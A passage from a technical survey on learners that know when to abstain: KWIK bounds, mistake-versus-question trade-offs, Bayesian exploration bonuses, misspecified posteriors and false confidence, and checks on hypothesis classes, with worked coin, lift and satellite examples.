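- A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than 10 members. The learner then switches to enumeration and needs fewer than 10 further questions.

The total is at most 20 questions, down from 99. Lowering the threshold as hypotheses are ruled out reduces the maximum to about √200, or 14. If k mistakes are allowed, Sayedi and colleagues bound the number of questions by (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)).

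They compare the problem to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, a person has to go up floor by floor, since a break ends the experiment, and may need 100 drops. With two eggs, she can drop the first from floor 14, then 27, then 39, and so on in shrinking steps. Once it breaks, she uses the second to search the remaining range floor by floor, and she never needs more than 14 drops in total. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, which uses up something scarce but leaves only a small range to search. An egg that survives corresponds to a ⊥ that eliminates many hypotheses at once.

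The learner can't choose which cases it sees, as the egg-dropper chooses floors. It chooses only whether to risk an answer.

If the hypotheses have equal weights, Sayedi and colleagues' rule can be applied using only a Bayesian posterior, because the size of the minority is its posterior weight times the number of surviving hypotheses. The rule sets a threshold on this size because it determines how many questions will follow a mistake, whereas Chow's rule sets a threshold on the minority's share, which is the chance of being wrong now.

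Counting hypotheses is impractical when there are exponentially many, so Sayedi and colleagues also found fast algorithms for particular classes. Suppose a lamp is on whenever at least one of the switches connected to it is on, and the learner doesn't know which of 20 switches are connected. If a switch it knows to be connected is on, it predicts light. If every switch that is on is known to be unconnected, it predicts darkness. Otherwise its prediction depends on how many unknown switches are on:

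- With two or more, it predicts light. If it is wrong, none of them is connected, so one mistake settles at least two switches.
- With exactly one, it outputs ⊥, and the answer settles that switch.

If it makes M mistakes, it therefore asks at most 20 − 2M questions. For example, it might make ten mistakes and ask no questions, or make four mistakes and ask 12 questions. A more elaborate version makes at most six mistakes and asks at most 30 − 3M questions. By comparison, the standard algorithm can make 20 mistakes, and a learner that must make none can need about a million questions.

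For straight-line boundaries, the method is close to a Bayesian committee. The learner draws many boundaries at random from those that still fit the data, answers if nearly all of them agree, and otherwise asks. This works even with infinitely many possible boundaries, as long as no case lies too close to the true boundary. In two dimensions with a margin of 0.1, the boundaries that fit all the data always make up at least 1/229 of the original space. If the learner always answers with the majority, it makes at most seven mistakes (log₂ 229, rounded down), apart from a small allowance for sampling error. If it is allowed k mistakes, the number of questions it asks is roughly proportional to 229^(1/k).

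### The extended Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses is only a rough guide to difficulty. A learner that must always answer can limit itself to one mistake when the hypotheses are a hundred rules that each label a single case "yes", but it may be forced to make six when they are a hundred possible load limits. In 1987 Nick Littlestone found a measure that gives the exact worst-case number of mistakes for such learners.

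The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the largest number of mistakes an environment can force by choosing each case, waiting for the prediction and then declaring it wrong. Some hypothesis in the class must still fit every label the environment has given. For the lift with 100 limits, the dimension is 6. If the limit can be any number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite, because there is always another load between the heaviest one carried and the lightest one refused. Goel and colleagues give the same example to show how far worst-case inputs can differ from i.i.d. ones, since the VC dimension of this class is only 1.

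Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, let the learner in the game abstain (⊥). For every case, the environment also has a label ready to use if the learner abstains. The extended dimension, ELdim(H, k), is the largest combined number of mistakes and abstentions that the environment can force on a learner that never makes more than k mistakes. Setting k = 0 gives the KWIK bound for a noise-free class. Their result covers learners that don't randomise.

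They also describe a learner that achieves this number. When the surviving hypotheses disagree about a case and the learner still has a mistake to spare, it compares three quantities:

1. the extended dimension of what would remain if it said "yes" and was wrong, with one fewer mistake to spare
2. the same if it said "no" and was wrong
3. the larger of the dimensions that could remain if it abstained, with its budget intact

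It then chooses the option with the smallest value. Once its budget is gone, it abstains on every disagreement.

In the lift example with 100 possible limits and a budget of one mistake, suppose 12 limits predict one label for the next load and 88 predict the other. If the learner sides with the majority and is wrong, 12 limits remain and it may need 11 questions. If it abstains, as many as 88 limits may remain, which can lead to 12 more mistakes and abstentions in total, so it answers. With a split of 14 to 86, a mistake could lead to 13 questions and an abstention to only 12 more mistakes and abstentions, so it abstains.

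For load limits, the extended dimension is the largest t for which

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of t. With one mistake and 100 limits, t = 13 gives 92 and t = 14 gives 106, so the answer is 13. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no class with the same number of hypotheses is harder than this.

| Mistakes permitted | Bound on questions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes and questions combined, at best (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
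|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |

Permitting one mistake reduces the number of questions far more than permitting any later one. Suppose a mistake is as bad as C questions. With one mistake permitted, the combined total, measured in questions, is at most C + 12, so by these bounds permitting no mistakes is better only if C is above 87. Permitting a second mistake is worthwhile if C is below 6. In the earlier example, where a mistake is a thousand times as bad as a question, enumeration is still the best choice. The last row also shows that the plain majority vote is wasteful, because it can make six mistakes, while a learner permitted four mistakes has at most six mistakes and questions in total.

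In some classes, a learner cannot reduce its mistakes by asking more questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" on all but at most three unknown cases, out of infinitely many. A learner that always says "yes" until corrected makes at most three mistakes and never asks a question. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if only two mistakes are allowed, no finite number of questions is enough, because the environment can keep presenting new cases and any of them could be an exception.

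### Two ways to need endless questions

In their 2008 paper, Lihong Li and his co-authors asked for a general measure of a class that would determine its KWIK bound. For noise-free rules, one such measure is the *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy later introduced for reinforcement learning. It is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which, for each case, some rule agrees with the truth on all the earlier cases but differs from it on that one. Enumeration abstains on exactly these cases, so for yes-or-no rules the eluder dimension equals enumeration's worst-case number of questions.

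*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, a 2014 paper, compares the eluder dimension to the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which none is a linear combination of the ones before it. The agent that learned path costs in the KWIK example followed this pattern. The eluder dimension extends the idea to nonlinear rules and approximate dependencies.

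*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for yes-or-no rules, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. The star number also determines whether an error-free learner with i.i.d. inputs can eventually stop abstaining. The threshold dimension is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is.

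A learner that must never be wrong can therefore fail on a class for either of two reasons. If infinitely many rules each have their own exception, the star number is infinite, though a learner that guesses may make only one mistake. If the limit of a lift can be any real number, the star number is only 2, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, so guessing doesn't help either.

Russo and Van Roy used the same measure to bound the losses of learners that act on optimistic estimates and of Bayesian learners that act on random draws from a posterior. The exploration results below include both kinds.

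### One coin, three numbers

With noise, a single observation no longer eliminates a hypothesis. Suppose a learner wants to know a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The KWIK bound for the coin gives

(1/(2 × 0.1²)) × ln(2/0.05) = 184.4

so the learner needs 185 tosses. A Bayesian who considers every bias equally likely can stop once her posterior puts 95% of its weight on a range no wider than 0.2, and then give the middle of that range as her estimate. If about half the tosses land heads, she needs about 96. If the coin seldom lands heads, she needs only about 20. After one head in 21 tosses, for example, her probability that the bias is below 0.2 is 95%, so she can stop and estimate it at 0.1.

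With 185 tosses, the share of heads will be off by more than 0.1 in at most 5% of runs, whatever the coin's bias. The Bayesian's 95% depends on her assumption that biases come from a uniform distribution. If they do, 95% of the coins that give one head in 21 tosses have a bias below 0.2. If a workshop instead makes only coins with a bias of 0.21, about 5% of them will give at most one head in 21 tosses, and she will be wrong about every one of those, though only by a little more than 0.1.

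Much of the difference between 185 and 96 tosses comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from priors. The inequality is convenient because it covers every bias with one short formula, but it is loose. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that about 100 tosses give the same guarantee for every coin. The reduction from 100 to 20 comes from using the results of the tosses to decide when to stop. A coin that rarely lands heads is less noisy than a fair one, so a learner can stop earlier, unless it must fix the number of tosses in advance.

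### Exploring an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, trying an action is the equivalent of asking a question, and the agent loses reward by doing it. Rmax and similar agents aim for a guarantee called *PAC-MDP*, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent acts within ε of the best policy for its actual environment on all but a limited number of steps. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of these exceptions, and the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

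An ideal Bayesian agent instead chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the next H steps, averaged over its beliefs. This average includes the benefit of what it will learn along the way, so the agent explores only when it expects exploration to increase its total reward over those steps. Computing its policy exactly is infeasible in all but very simple problems, because the agent would have to plan over every state of belief it might reach.

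Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, found a cheap approximation. Their agent plans as if its average beliefs about the environment were correct, but adds a bonus to the reward of each action:

bonus = β/(1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, plus the number of imaginary tries its prior is worth. They prove that with β = 2H², with high probability, the agent is within ε of the ideal Bayesian agent on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The standard PAC-MDP bound at the time was about |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³. For an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.05, the Bayesian bound is 200 times smaller, leaving out constants and logarithms. But the PAC-MDP bound is relative to the best policy for the real environment, while the Bayesian bound is relative to what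 a Bayesian would do given the same beliefs.

Kolter and Ng prove that an agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n can fail the PAC-MDP standard, and they conclude that Bayesian exploration itself fails it.

Their proof uses a gambling machine with two levers. The first pays $1 with a probability of 0.75, which the agent doesn't know. The second always pays a known amount slightly below the first lever's expected payout of $0.75. The proof works for β = 2.5 if that amount is $0.732. After 134 tries of the first lever, the bonus is down to about 0.019, while luck can easily shift the average payout by 0.04. There is then at least a 15% chance that the average plus the bonus is below 0.732. If so, the agent switches to the second lever and never goes back, because it gets no more data about the first.

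A close relative of this agent, which Strehl and Littman designed to meet the PAC-MDP standard, uses a bonus of β/√n. After the same 134 tries its bonus is still 0.22, so it keeps testing the first lever. This persistence is expensive if the first lever really is worse. Suppose it pays out only 70% of the time. With average luck, the agents would need roughly this many tries to give it up:

| Agent | Tries of the worse lever |
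|---|---|
| Bonus of 2.5/(1 + n) | 80 |
| Bonus of 2.5/√n | 6,100 |
| KWIK coin learner, ε = 0.018, δ = 0.05 | 5,700 |

The KWIK learner makes the same 5,700 tries when the first lever is better, and then has at least a 95% chance of choosing correctly from then on. The agent with the smaller bonus risks losing $0.018 on every later pull. Kolter and Ng call their example "fairly extreme" and point out that the loss is small even here.

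Kolter and Ng also ran a small simulation with five states in a row and two actions. At each step, the agent had a 20% chance of doing the opposite of what it intended. They compared the two bonuses over 500 trials of 5,000 steps, using the best β they could find for each, which was 2.5 in both cases. The agent with the faster-shrinking bonus earned more, and getting stuck with an inferior policy was not a serious problem. But the theorem requires a much larger β of 72 for this task. For ε = 0.1, its bound allows more than 46 million suboptimal steps even without the constant and the logarithm, so it gives no guarantee for a run of 5,000 steps. Kolter and Ng say the test is too small to be a rigorous evaluation.

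### Acting on draws from the posterior

*Posterior sampling* explores without a bonus. The agent draws one model of the environment at random from its posterior, acts as if that model were true, then updates and draws again. In the lever example, suppose the agent started with a uniform prior and the first lever has paid out 94 times in 134 tries. The posterior probability that it is better than the second lever is then about 20%. A posterior-sampling agent therefore keeps choosing it about one time in five, and the new data can correct an estimate that bad luck made too low. The agent with the bonus of 2.5/(1 + n) has stopped choosing the first lever by this point.

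*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012; first circulated in 2009) combines sampling with optimism. Lihong Li and Michael Littman, who had introduced KWIK in 2008, co-wrote it. Its algorithm, BOSS ("best of sampled set"), draws K models and merges them into one, using for each action in each state the sampled model that makes that action look best. It then follows the best plan for the merged model and draws new models once it has tried an action often enough.

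If BOSS takes ten draws in the lever example, there is about an 89% chance that the first lever is better in at least one of them, so BOSS would usually keep testing it. Asmuth and colleagues prove a PAC-MDP-style guarantee for this Bayesian method. With high probability, it achieves near-optimal reward after a number of steps that depends on the prior and on how fast the posterior converges.

The extra optimism doesn't always help. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that BOSS did about as well as posterior sampling on simple problems such as the five-state chain. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes BOSS and its variants as robust but prone to exploring too much. It also describes BOSS itself as sensitive to the setting that controls when it samples. One later variant draws more models when the posterior variance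 is high. According to the survey, this reduced computation and increased reward.

The guarantees also may not hold in the experiments that seem to support them. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) observes that papers proposing PAC-MDP algorithms have rarely tested them, and that those that did usually tuned the parameters until the algorithm performed well but was no longer PAC-MDP.

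## What happens when the prior or the hypothesis class is wrong

The KWIK and Bayesian guarantees both require the true hypothesis to be in the hypothesis class, and the Bayesian ones also require it to have enough prior weight. If the true hypothesis is in the class but starts with too little weight, evidence that favours it over its rivals will raise that weight. The learner may make serious errors in the meantime, though, and in the tank case it might never see such evidence. If the true hypothesis is missing from the class (*misspecification*), no amount of evidence can give it any weight. Because the posterior weights must still sum to one, all of the weight goes to wrong hypotheses.

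### Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 40% of the time, or 60%. Both are equally wrong, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. So

log-odds of 60% over 40% = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5

One hypothesis passes a posterior probability of 0.99 once the numbers of heads and tails differ by 12, for example with 506 heads and 494 tails. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times usually gives a larger difference, since the standard deviation of the difference is about 32. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate that the posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27.2% of runs of 1,000 tosses. In the other 73%, the learner gives a false hypothesis a probability above 0.99. After a million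 tosses, this happens in more than 99% of runs.

Here is a typical run, with 516 heads in 1,000 tosses:

| | Before any toss | After 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on 60% | 0.5 | 0.999998 |
| Predictive probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Disagreement variance | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| Squared distance from the true probability | 0 | 0.01 |

The learner's initial prediction was exactly right because its two errors cancelled out. The tosses made the prediction worse and removed nearly all the posterior spread. A learner that asked only when its hypotheses made different predictions would have stopped asking by now.

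The learner could have prevented this by giving the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair, a prior weight of just one in a million. After the same 1,000 tosses, that hypothesis would have had a posterior probability of about 69%. After 2,000 tosses with 1,022 heads, the odds in its favour would have been more than 100 million to one.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that, in an infinite class, a Bayesian posterior can fail to converge to the truth even when the class contains the truth and the prior covers the whole class. This happens because the prior gives so little weight to the neighbourhood of the truth that no amount of data compensates for it.

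### When one hypothesis is a little less wrong

Exact ties between wrong hypotheses are rare, but near ties cause a similar problem. Yang and Zhu replace the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is closer to the truth, so its posterior must eventually approach 1. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of runs. The chance of this is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem doesn't arise if both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction. With 40% and 42%, for example, the posterior soon favors the better one.

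Overconfidence about a hypothesis doesn't always lead to bad predictions. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, someone tests an accurate balance and compares the hypothesis that it reads too low by some unknown amount with the hypothesis that it reads too high. With plenty of data, the posterior probability of "too low" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But under either hypothesis, the balance's estimated error is close to zero, so the two make nearly the same predictions. Overconfidence harms predictions when the competing hypotheses still differ after being fitted to the data.

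Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring evolutionary trees from DNA give such high probabilities, even to conflicting trees. The probabilities are so often 100% that many papers print only the lower ones. The first such calculation, on five species of apes, used just 739 positions in the DNA and gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Analyses of the same genes can support different trees with near certainty, depending on whether they use the DNA or the proteins it encodes.

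Each hypothesis in these studies combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes, and the model is always too simple. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some positions change faster than others, then analysed it with a model in which all positions change at the same rate. The candidates included the true tree, and with unlimited data the analysis would have chosen it. But with 10,000 positions, the analysis gave a wrong tree a posterior above 0.99 in 16.6% of data sets.

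*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) documents the same pattern in economics and neuroscience. The posterior often concentrates on one model even though other measures don't strongly favor any model, and a moderate change in the data can shift it to a different one.

For the coin, a Bayesian could avoid the problem by considering every bias from 0 to 1, since that class includes 0.5. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, notes that statisticians are usually happy with full Bayesian inference for continuous quantities like the coin's bias. They trust it less for choosing among separate models, even though either kind of problem can be turned into the other. According to the post, no theory yet covers both.

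### A regression that more data makes worse

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a simple problem in which a misspecified Bayesian learner fails to settle on the best hypothesis it has.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, both x and y are zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero. The learner considers polynomials up to degree 50, including the constant zero, which has substantial prior weight. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is the same everywhere, when there is none at x = 0.

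As data accumulate, the posterior moves towards more and more complicated polynomials and the predictions get worse, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the right curve and so ought to help. A learner trained only on the noisy points, for which its assumption holds, predicts very well.

This happens because a mixture of bad hypotheses can fit the data better than any single good one, as the even mixture of 40% and 60% did for the fair coin. A mixture of many wavy curves that all pass near zero at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere resembles noise that varies with x, which no single hypothesis in the class can represent. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. It also distorts the measurement of ambiguity, because part of the disagreement among the curves now represents noise.

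Their evidence is experimental, and they don't prove that the learner would keep failing with unlimited data. In a related problem with a single large but finite model, it eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

### Giving the data less influence

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a *tempered posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

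tempered weight of h ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never updates its prior. Values in between make it learn more slowly. With η = 0.4, for example, a hundred tosses shift the odds as much as forty would under Bayes' rule.

The right η depends on how wrong the model is, which is unknown. Putting a prior on η and updating it as usual doesn't work, because the learner still fits curves that are too complicated. Grünwald and van Ommen's *SafeBayes* method has the learner predict the data points one at a time and picks the η with the lowest total loss. It scores the hypotheses individually rather than scoring their average, so a mixture of bad hypotheses no longer gets a good score. In the polynomial example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

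Tempering can't add a missing hypothesis, though. For the two wrong coin hypotheses, after 1,000 tosses, a fixed η of 0.4 reduces the share of runs with a posterior above 0.99 from 73% to about 36%, but by 10,000 tosses the share rises to 77%.

In *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller (2020) propose a different way to make the posterior less extreme, called *BayesBag*. It creates many new data sets by resampling the original with replacement, computes the posterior for each, and averages the results. For the coin, after very many tosses, the average is roughly the share of resampled data sets in which heads outnumber tails. Across runs, this share is about equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the average favours one hypothesis by more than 99 to 1 in only about 2% of runs. This is a large improvement, but the learner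 still cannot conclude that both hypotheses are wrong.

### False confidence with a correct model

A Bayesian can be confidently wrong in particular cases even if the model is right. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, start from a practical problem. When two satellites are due to pass close to each other, operators estimate the distance between them from tracking data and compute the probability of a collision. Let R be the satellites' combined radius, and S the standard deviation of the estimated offset in each direction. The computed probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

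1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

When S is ten times R, the computed collision risk is at most 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lower the computed risk further.

Operators do take small probabilities seriously, and one NASA group treats anything above 0.00044 as high risk. When the tracking error S is ten times the combined radius R, this threshold catches about 91% of head-on collisions. At twenty times it catches 65%, and above about 34 times it catches none. For a combined radius of five metres, the operator can get a warning only if the tracking error is below about 170 metres. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold gives consistent protection.

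If a posterior spreads its probability continuously over a range of values, with a density that stays finite, then it can strongly support false claims. For any true value and any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a false claim that the posterior will almost always support at that level. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the posterior gives it hardly any probability. The claim that the value lies outside this region is false, but the posterior gives it nearly all the probability. More data don't remove the problem, because one can always choose a smaller region.

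Balch and colleagues blame the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must sum to one. When the data are poor, an operator has little reason to believe that a collision will happen, so under this rule she must believe strongly that the satellite is safe. They would let the two beliefs sum to less than one, as the lower probabilities of a credal set do. The operator would then move the satellite whenever a collision is within the range of outcomes plausible given the data. With a 95% range, a combined radius of five metres and a tracking error of 50 metres, she would move it if the estimated distance were below about 127 metres. She would therefore act in at least 95% of real collisions, but would also make many unnecessary manoeuvres.

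Balch and colleagues conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". A Bayesian can answer that the 99.5% is correct on average. If satellites' true offsets are spread evenly, only one in 200 of the encounters that look like direct hits at this level of precision really is one. At a 0.5% chance of collision, the satellite is worth moving if a collision is more than 200 times as bad as a manoeuvre. The two sides disagree about which guarantee the operator needs. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over encounters, while Balch and colleagues want one that holds for the encounters that end in collision. They accept that false confidence matters only when it affects a claim that somebody cares about, and users have to check case by case whether it does.

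### Certain of reaching the truth

Bayesians sometimes defend a doubtful prior by pointing to theorems on which an open-minded learner is certain to converge to the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that these theorems are an embarrassment. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

In one of Belot's examples, a learner sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and must judge whether the number is rational, meaning its digits eventually repeat. For any Bayesian learner, infinitely many sequences would prevent her from converging to the right answer.

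Such a sequence is easy to construct for a learner who gives positive probability to every rational number and to every finite string of opening digits. We show her zeros until her probability for "rational" passes 0.9, then the digits of an irrational number chosen to bring it below 0.1, then zeros again. Repeating this makes her probability swing back and forth forever. The resulting number must be irrational, since she would eventually have recognised a rational one, but she never settles on that answer.

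Her own prior assigns probability zero to ever seeing a sequence like this. She must therefore be certain that she will reach the truth, even though she could fail in many ways. Belot complains that Bayesian theory makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that the convergence theorems depend on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule, and they are free to doubt that they will converge.
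- Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, think that Belot's standard of modesty defeats itself, because meeting it requires extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. They would call a Bayesian modest if new facts that she shares with her rivals can settle their disagreements.
- Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that Cisewski and colleagues attribute conditions to Belot that he doesn't endorse, and that a more compelling version of his argument is available. They then answer that version by extending Elga's appeal to probabilities that need not be countably additive.

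The example shows that a learner that has to decide when to ask can't take its certainty of converging as evidence that its prior is adequate, because that certainty comes from the prior itself. The forecaster's certainty of being calibrated in Dawid's theorem likewise comes from the forecaster's own prior.

### KWIK outside its class

A KWIK learner has no prior to get wrong, but it still relies on its hypothesis class being right. In the fair-coin example, suppose the class contains only 40% and 60%, and the learner must be accurate to within 5 percentage points. Its bound still limits how many times it may abstain. Once it reaches that limit, it has to answer 40% or 60%, and either is off by 10 points.

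Without noise, the failure can be harder to notice. Suppose a lift has a load limit somewhere between 1 and 100 crates, but also doesn't move with fewer than five crates because its sensor doesn't register them. The learner considers only load limits. It first sees a load of 50 crates, outputs ⊥, and observes that the lift carries them. Every surviving hypothesis now has a limit of at least 50, so all of them predict that the lift will carry three crates. The learner makes this wrong prediction and, because it didn't abstain, sees no label that would correct it. It will abstain again only for loads above 50, where its assumption is true, so it can keep making the same mistake forever.

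With yes-or-no labels, the version space never becomes empty under the KWIK protocol, even when the class is wrong, so the learner never gets that proof of the error. The learner sees a label only when it abstains, and it abstains only when some surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and others predict "no", so at least one survives whichever label arrives.

With numerical outputs, the algorithm can discover that its hypothesis class is wrong. In Li and colleagues' example of the union algorithm, the two learners predicted 3 and 5/3 for the third input, so an output of 2 would have eliminated both. But the algorithm can discover the error only on an input where the learners disagree, and it may have answered many others wrongly by then. An operator could also check a random sample of the answers. If she checked one answer in 100, the algorithm would give 100 wrong answers on average by the time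 she caught one.

Taylor and colleagues hoped for a learner that notices when none of its hypotheses can model the world well and flags its predictions. The nearest existing framework they found was *agnostic KWIK learning*, which István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2011. It covers some cases in which the truth is outside the hypothesis class, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

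The path-cost problem illustrates why small deviations matter so much. The agent worked out the cost of [0, 1, 1] by subtracting the cost of [1, 0, 0] from that of [1, 1, 1]. If each real cost can differ from the linear rule by up to 0.1, the answer could be wrong by up to 0.3, because the two observed costs and the unknown one may all be off. Longer calculations accumulate more errors. The agent can no longer determine all the other costs from a few observations, so it has to ask about many more edges directly.

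### A rule with a few exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri study a mild form of misspecification for yes-or-no labels. They assume that some hypothesis in the class is wrong on at most *l* cases, and they ask what a learner can still guarantee if it sees every label.

Their earlier example, in which the answer is "yes" on all but a few unknown cases, fits this description if the class contains only the hypothesis "always yes". As that example showed, a learner allowed fewer than *l* mistakes may have to abstain without limit. Randomising its answers doesn't help. For some infinite classes, the learner must be allowed at least *l* + *d* mistakes, where *d* is the Littlestone dimension.

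KWIK's standard of no mistakes is therefore out of reach as soon as there may be one exception. If the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least *l*, and the class is finite, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most

e × (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1 − *l*))

With 100 hypotheses and up to three exceptions, the bounds are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Most mistakes and abstentions combined |
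|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | No limit |
| 3 | 1,087 |
| 4 | 135 |
| 5 | 75 |

Allowing one or two mistakes more than the number of exceptions makes a large difference. However, the learner has to know *l* in advance, and the result is useful only if there are few exceptions. If the operators care about tank type and the class contains only the brightness rule, every sunny American tank is an exception.

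### Checking the model against the data

A learner that can't rely on its hypothesis class can still test it. In a *posterior predictive check*, a statistician simulates new data from the fitted model and looks for ways the real data differ. For the fair coin, a learner that is sure that the chance of heads is 60% expects about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15. It actually saw 516, which is far below that range, so the check exposes the problem.

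With less data, a wrong hypothesis can reach a high posterior probability before the check detects a problem. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 27% chance that one of the two hypotheses has a posterior probability above 0.99, which requires at least 56 heads or 56 tails. But 56 heads is unremarkable for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so the check does not detect the error.

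The check must also compare the model with real data. *Simulation-based calibration*, another common test, draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks whether the posterior recovers those values at the right rate. It can find errors in the computation, but it can't show that the model is wrong, because the simulated data come from the model itself. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, an analysis of the horsefly family mostly passed its calibration tests, but comparing the estimated trees with trees simulated from the fitted model showed that the assumptions about the tree's shape were wrong.

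No check of this kind would help with the tanks, because the brightness rule fits every photograph.

### Reserving weight for "none of these"

A Bayesian learner can reserve some prior probability for the possibility that all the listed hypotheses are wrong, but must then specify how probable the data would be in that case. For the coin, the learner could reserve 1% for "some other bias", with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 56 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of this catch-all hypothesis falls to about 0.3%, so the learner would not detect the problem any earlier than with the predictive check. After 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability is about 99.9%.

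A catch-all is much harder to write for the tank pictures. If "none of these" means that the labels could be anything, it gives each label a probability of 1/2, while the brightness rule gives each one a probability of 1. Twenty photographs therefore reduce the catch-all's odds against the brightness rule by a factor of about a million. To remain plausible, the catch-all would have to predict the same labels as the brightness rule for all the photographs taken so far and become uncertain on new kinds of picture. Its designers would need to decide what counts as a new kind, which is the problem they wanted the learner to solve.

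Yang and Zhu discuss a similar remedy for evolutionary trees, which gives some prior weight to trees where several species split off at the same moment. This removes the false certainty in their simplest example, but biologists may not find such trees plausible, and the results depend heavily on how much weight the trees get.

### Testing the learner's promise

PAC learning guarantees high accuracy if the truth is in the learner's hypothesis class, so poor accuracy is evidence that it isn't. This test doesn't require anyone to describe the alternatives to the class. *Evaluating Bias During Pac-Learning* (Chrisman, 1989) uses it to convert any reasonable PAC learner into one that either returns an accurate rule or reports that its class is bad. ("Bias" here means the learner's choice of class.) The designer can make this output as reliable as she likes, whether or not the class is right.

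Suppose the operator wants an error rate of at most 1%, and the learner has trained on enough examples to do far better than that if its hypothesis class is right. The operator tests the learned rule on 299 fresh examples and accepts it only if it makes no errors. A rule with an error rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

The test can accept a class that doesn't contain the truth, as long as it contains a good enough approximation, which is often all the operator needs. But the approximation only has to be good on the distribution that supplied the test examples. The brightness rule would classify another 299 photographs from the same two days without an error, so exposing its flaw takes a photograph of an American tank in sunshine.

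## What tests on neural networks and language models show

Each setting of a neural network's adjustable numbers, its *weights*, is a separate hypothesis. With millions of weights, nobody can list the settings that fit the data or compute an exact posterior over them. *Ambiguity Detection*, a forum proposal for more cautious classifiers, notes that nobody knows an efficient KWIK algorithm for classes like these. (The post also mistakenly says that KWIK assumes i.i.d. data. In KWIK, the environment may choose any inputs.) Researchers have therefore tested approximate posteriors, and forms of abstention that have no KWIK bound.

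### Approximating the posterior

Sampling approximates the posterior most faithfully. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The learner then averages the predictions of the sampled networks. *Variational* methods are faster. They look for the distribution closest to the posterior within a simple family, such as one with an independent bell curve for each weight. An *ensemble* is simpler than either. The designer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and treats the results as a few draws from the posterior.

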